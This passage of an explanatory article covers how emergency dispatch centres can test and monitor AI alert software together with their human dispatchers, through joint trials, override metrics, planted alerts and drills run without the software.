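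The arrangement is unsuitable when only one crew is free, because a false response could leave the next patient without an ambulance. The software could switch to asking for approval whenever few crews are available. The arrangement is also unsuitable for evacuation orders and missile warnings, because people act on them immediately. In Hawaii, the correction reached phones 38 minutes after the false missile alert, too late to be of much use.

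### Why explanations alone have a mixed record

An explanation from the software leaves the decision and the staffing as they are, and it helps if it lets the operator see a mistake she would otherwise have missed. But software usually builds its explanation from the same information that caused the mistake. If it transcribed "he's not breathing right" as "he's breathing all right", it will highlight the wrong words as its reason for raising no alert, and the highlight may make the dispatcher more confident.

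Reading an explanation also takes attention away from listening. One that takes five seconds to read adds more than eight minutes over 100 alerts, and a dispatcher who reads only the verdict gets no benefit from the rest. In the Ohio State experiment, a prominent prediction overwhelmed the annotations beside it. The first of the same researchers' preliminary design principles, as Ohio State University summarises them, is that a machine should show people where it doesn't match the world, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself.

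For a dispatcher, that could mean a button that replays the three seconds of the call behind an alert, or a notice that the software does badly on calls through an interpreter. Either gives her something to compare with what she knows, whereas a list of reasons only shows how the software reached its conclusion.

### Testing the person and the software together

Any of these remedies could fail in a particular centre. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes a way to measure how people and automation perform together as conditions get harder. Its developers report in AI Frontiers that every technology they have tested performed impressively on its own, but that each joint test revealed significant vulnerabilities. They have a stake in the method, but admit that it is slow and expensive compared with testing software alone. They are working on a simpler version for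 people without much training in statistics.

Before launch, a centre could run a small test of this kind:

1. Choose recorded calls whose outcomes are known, including some with gasping, poor sound or an interpreter.
2. Prepare four versions of each call: without software, with good advice, with mediocre advice that comes late or sounds unsure, and with wrong advice.
3. Make some of the wrong advice false alerts and some of it silence during a real arrest.
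4. Give each dispatcher a mixture of versions, but never the same call twice.
5. Report the results for each kind of advice separately, since an average can hide serious failures.

With 20 dispatchers handling 40 calls each, the test would produce 200 answers for each version. If dispatchers caught half of the wrong advice, the centre would know that rate to within about seven percentage points. The actual margin would be somewhat wider because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. At three minutes a call, the test would take 40 hours of staff time.

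| What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from answering to the first compression or to dispatch | whether the software's head start reaches the patient |
| Share of false alerts stopped | whether the check meets its break-even rate |
| Share of the software's misses caught | whether dispatchers still listen when no alert shows |
| Overrides that were right and overrides that were wrong | whether dispatchers disagree in the right cases |
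| Time taken to approve a proposal | approvals too quick for anyone to have read it |

The total override rate is of little use by itself. A dispatcher who overrules 10% of proposals may be correcting the software's worst mistakes or rejecting some of its best advice.

The test will probably make staff look more attentive than they usually are, because they know they are being watched and because wrong advice on a quarter of calls soon makes people suspicious. After launch, the centre should therefore keep measuring attention on ordinary shifts, using planted proposals and hiding the alert on a random share of calls, as the Copenhagen trial did. If hiding alerts seems too risky, the centre can delay them instead.

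A centre that receives five alerts a day would see 82 false ones in about 20 days, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 20%. Wrong rejections take much longer to measure. The centre would get about 330 real alerts in a year, and if dispatchers rejected 5% of them, it could estimate that rate only to within about 2.4 percentage points. Because wrong rejections cause most of the harm in the example, supervisors should review each one without waiting for the annual figure.

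Kahn and colleagues recommend updating an organisation's policies as its technology changes. The centre should also repeat at least part of the test after a major software update, since AI Frontiers warns that a patch for one failure can introduce another. The centre should report recruits' results separately.

The centre also needs drills without the software. Once a month, in a quiet hour, dispatchers could choose ambulances from a map and written notes while the program records its own choices, hidden from them. A supervisor could stop the drill if calls build up, and compare the two sets of choices afterwards. If the centre also timed dispatchers on the same task before the software's launch, it could check whether they have become slower since.

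Some drills should use a simulator and begin with an unannounced failure, such as a panel that has frozen but looks normal. FirstEnergy's operators went well over an hour without realising that their alarms had stopped. These drills would show how long dispatchers take to notice the failure, whom they tell and whether the paper forms are where dispatchers expect them to be.
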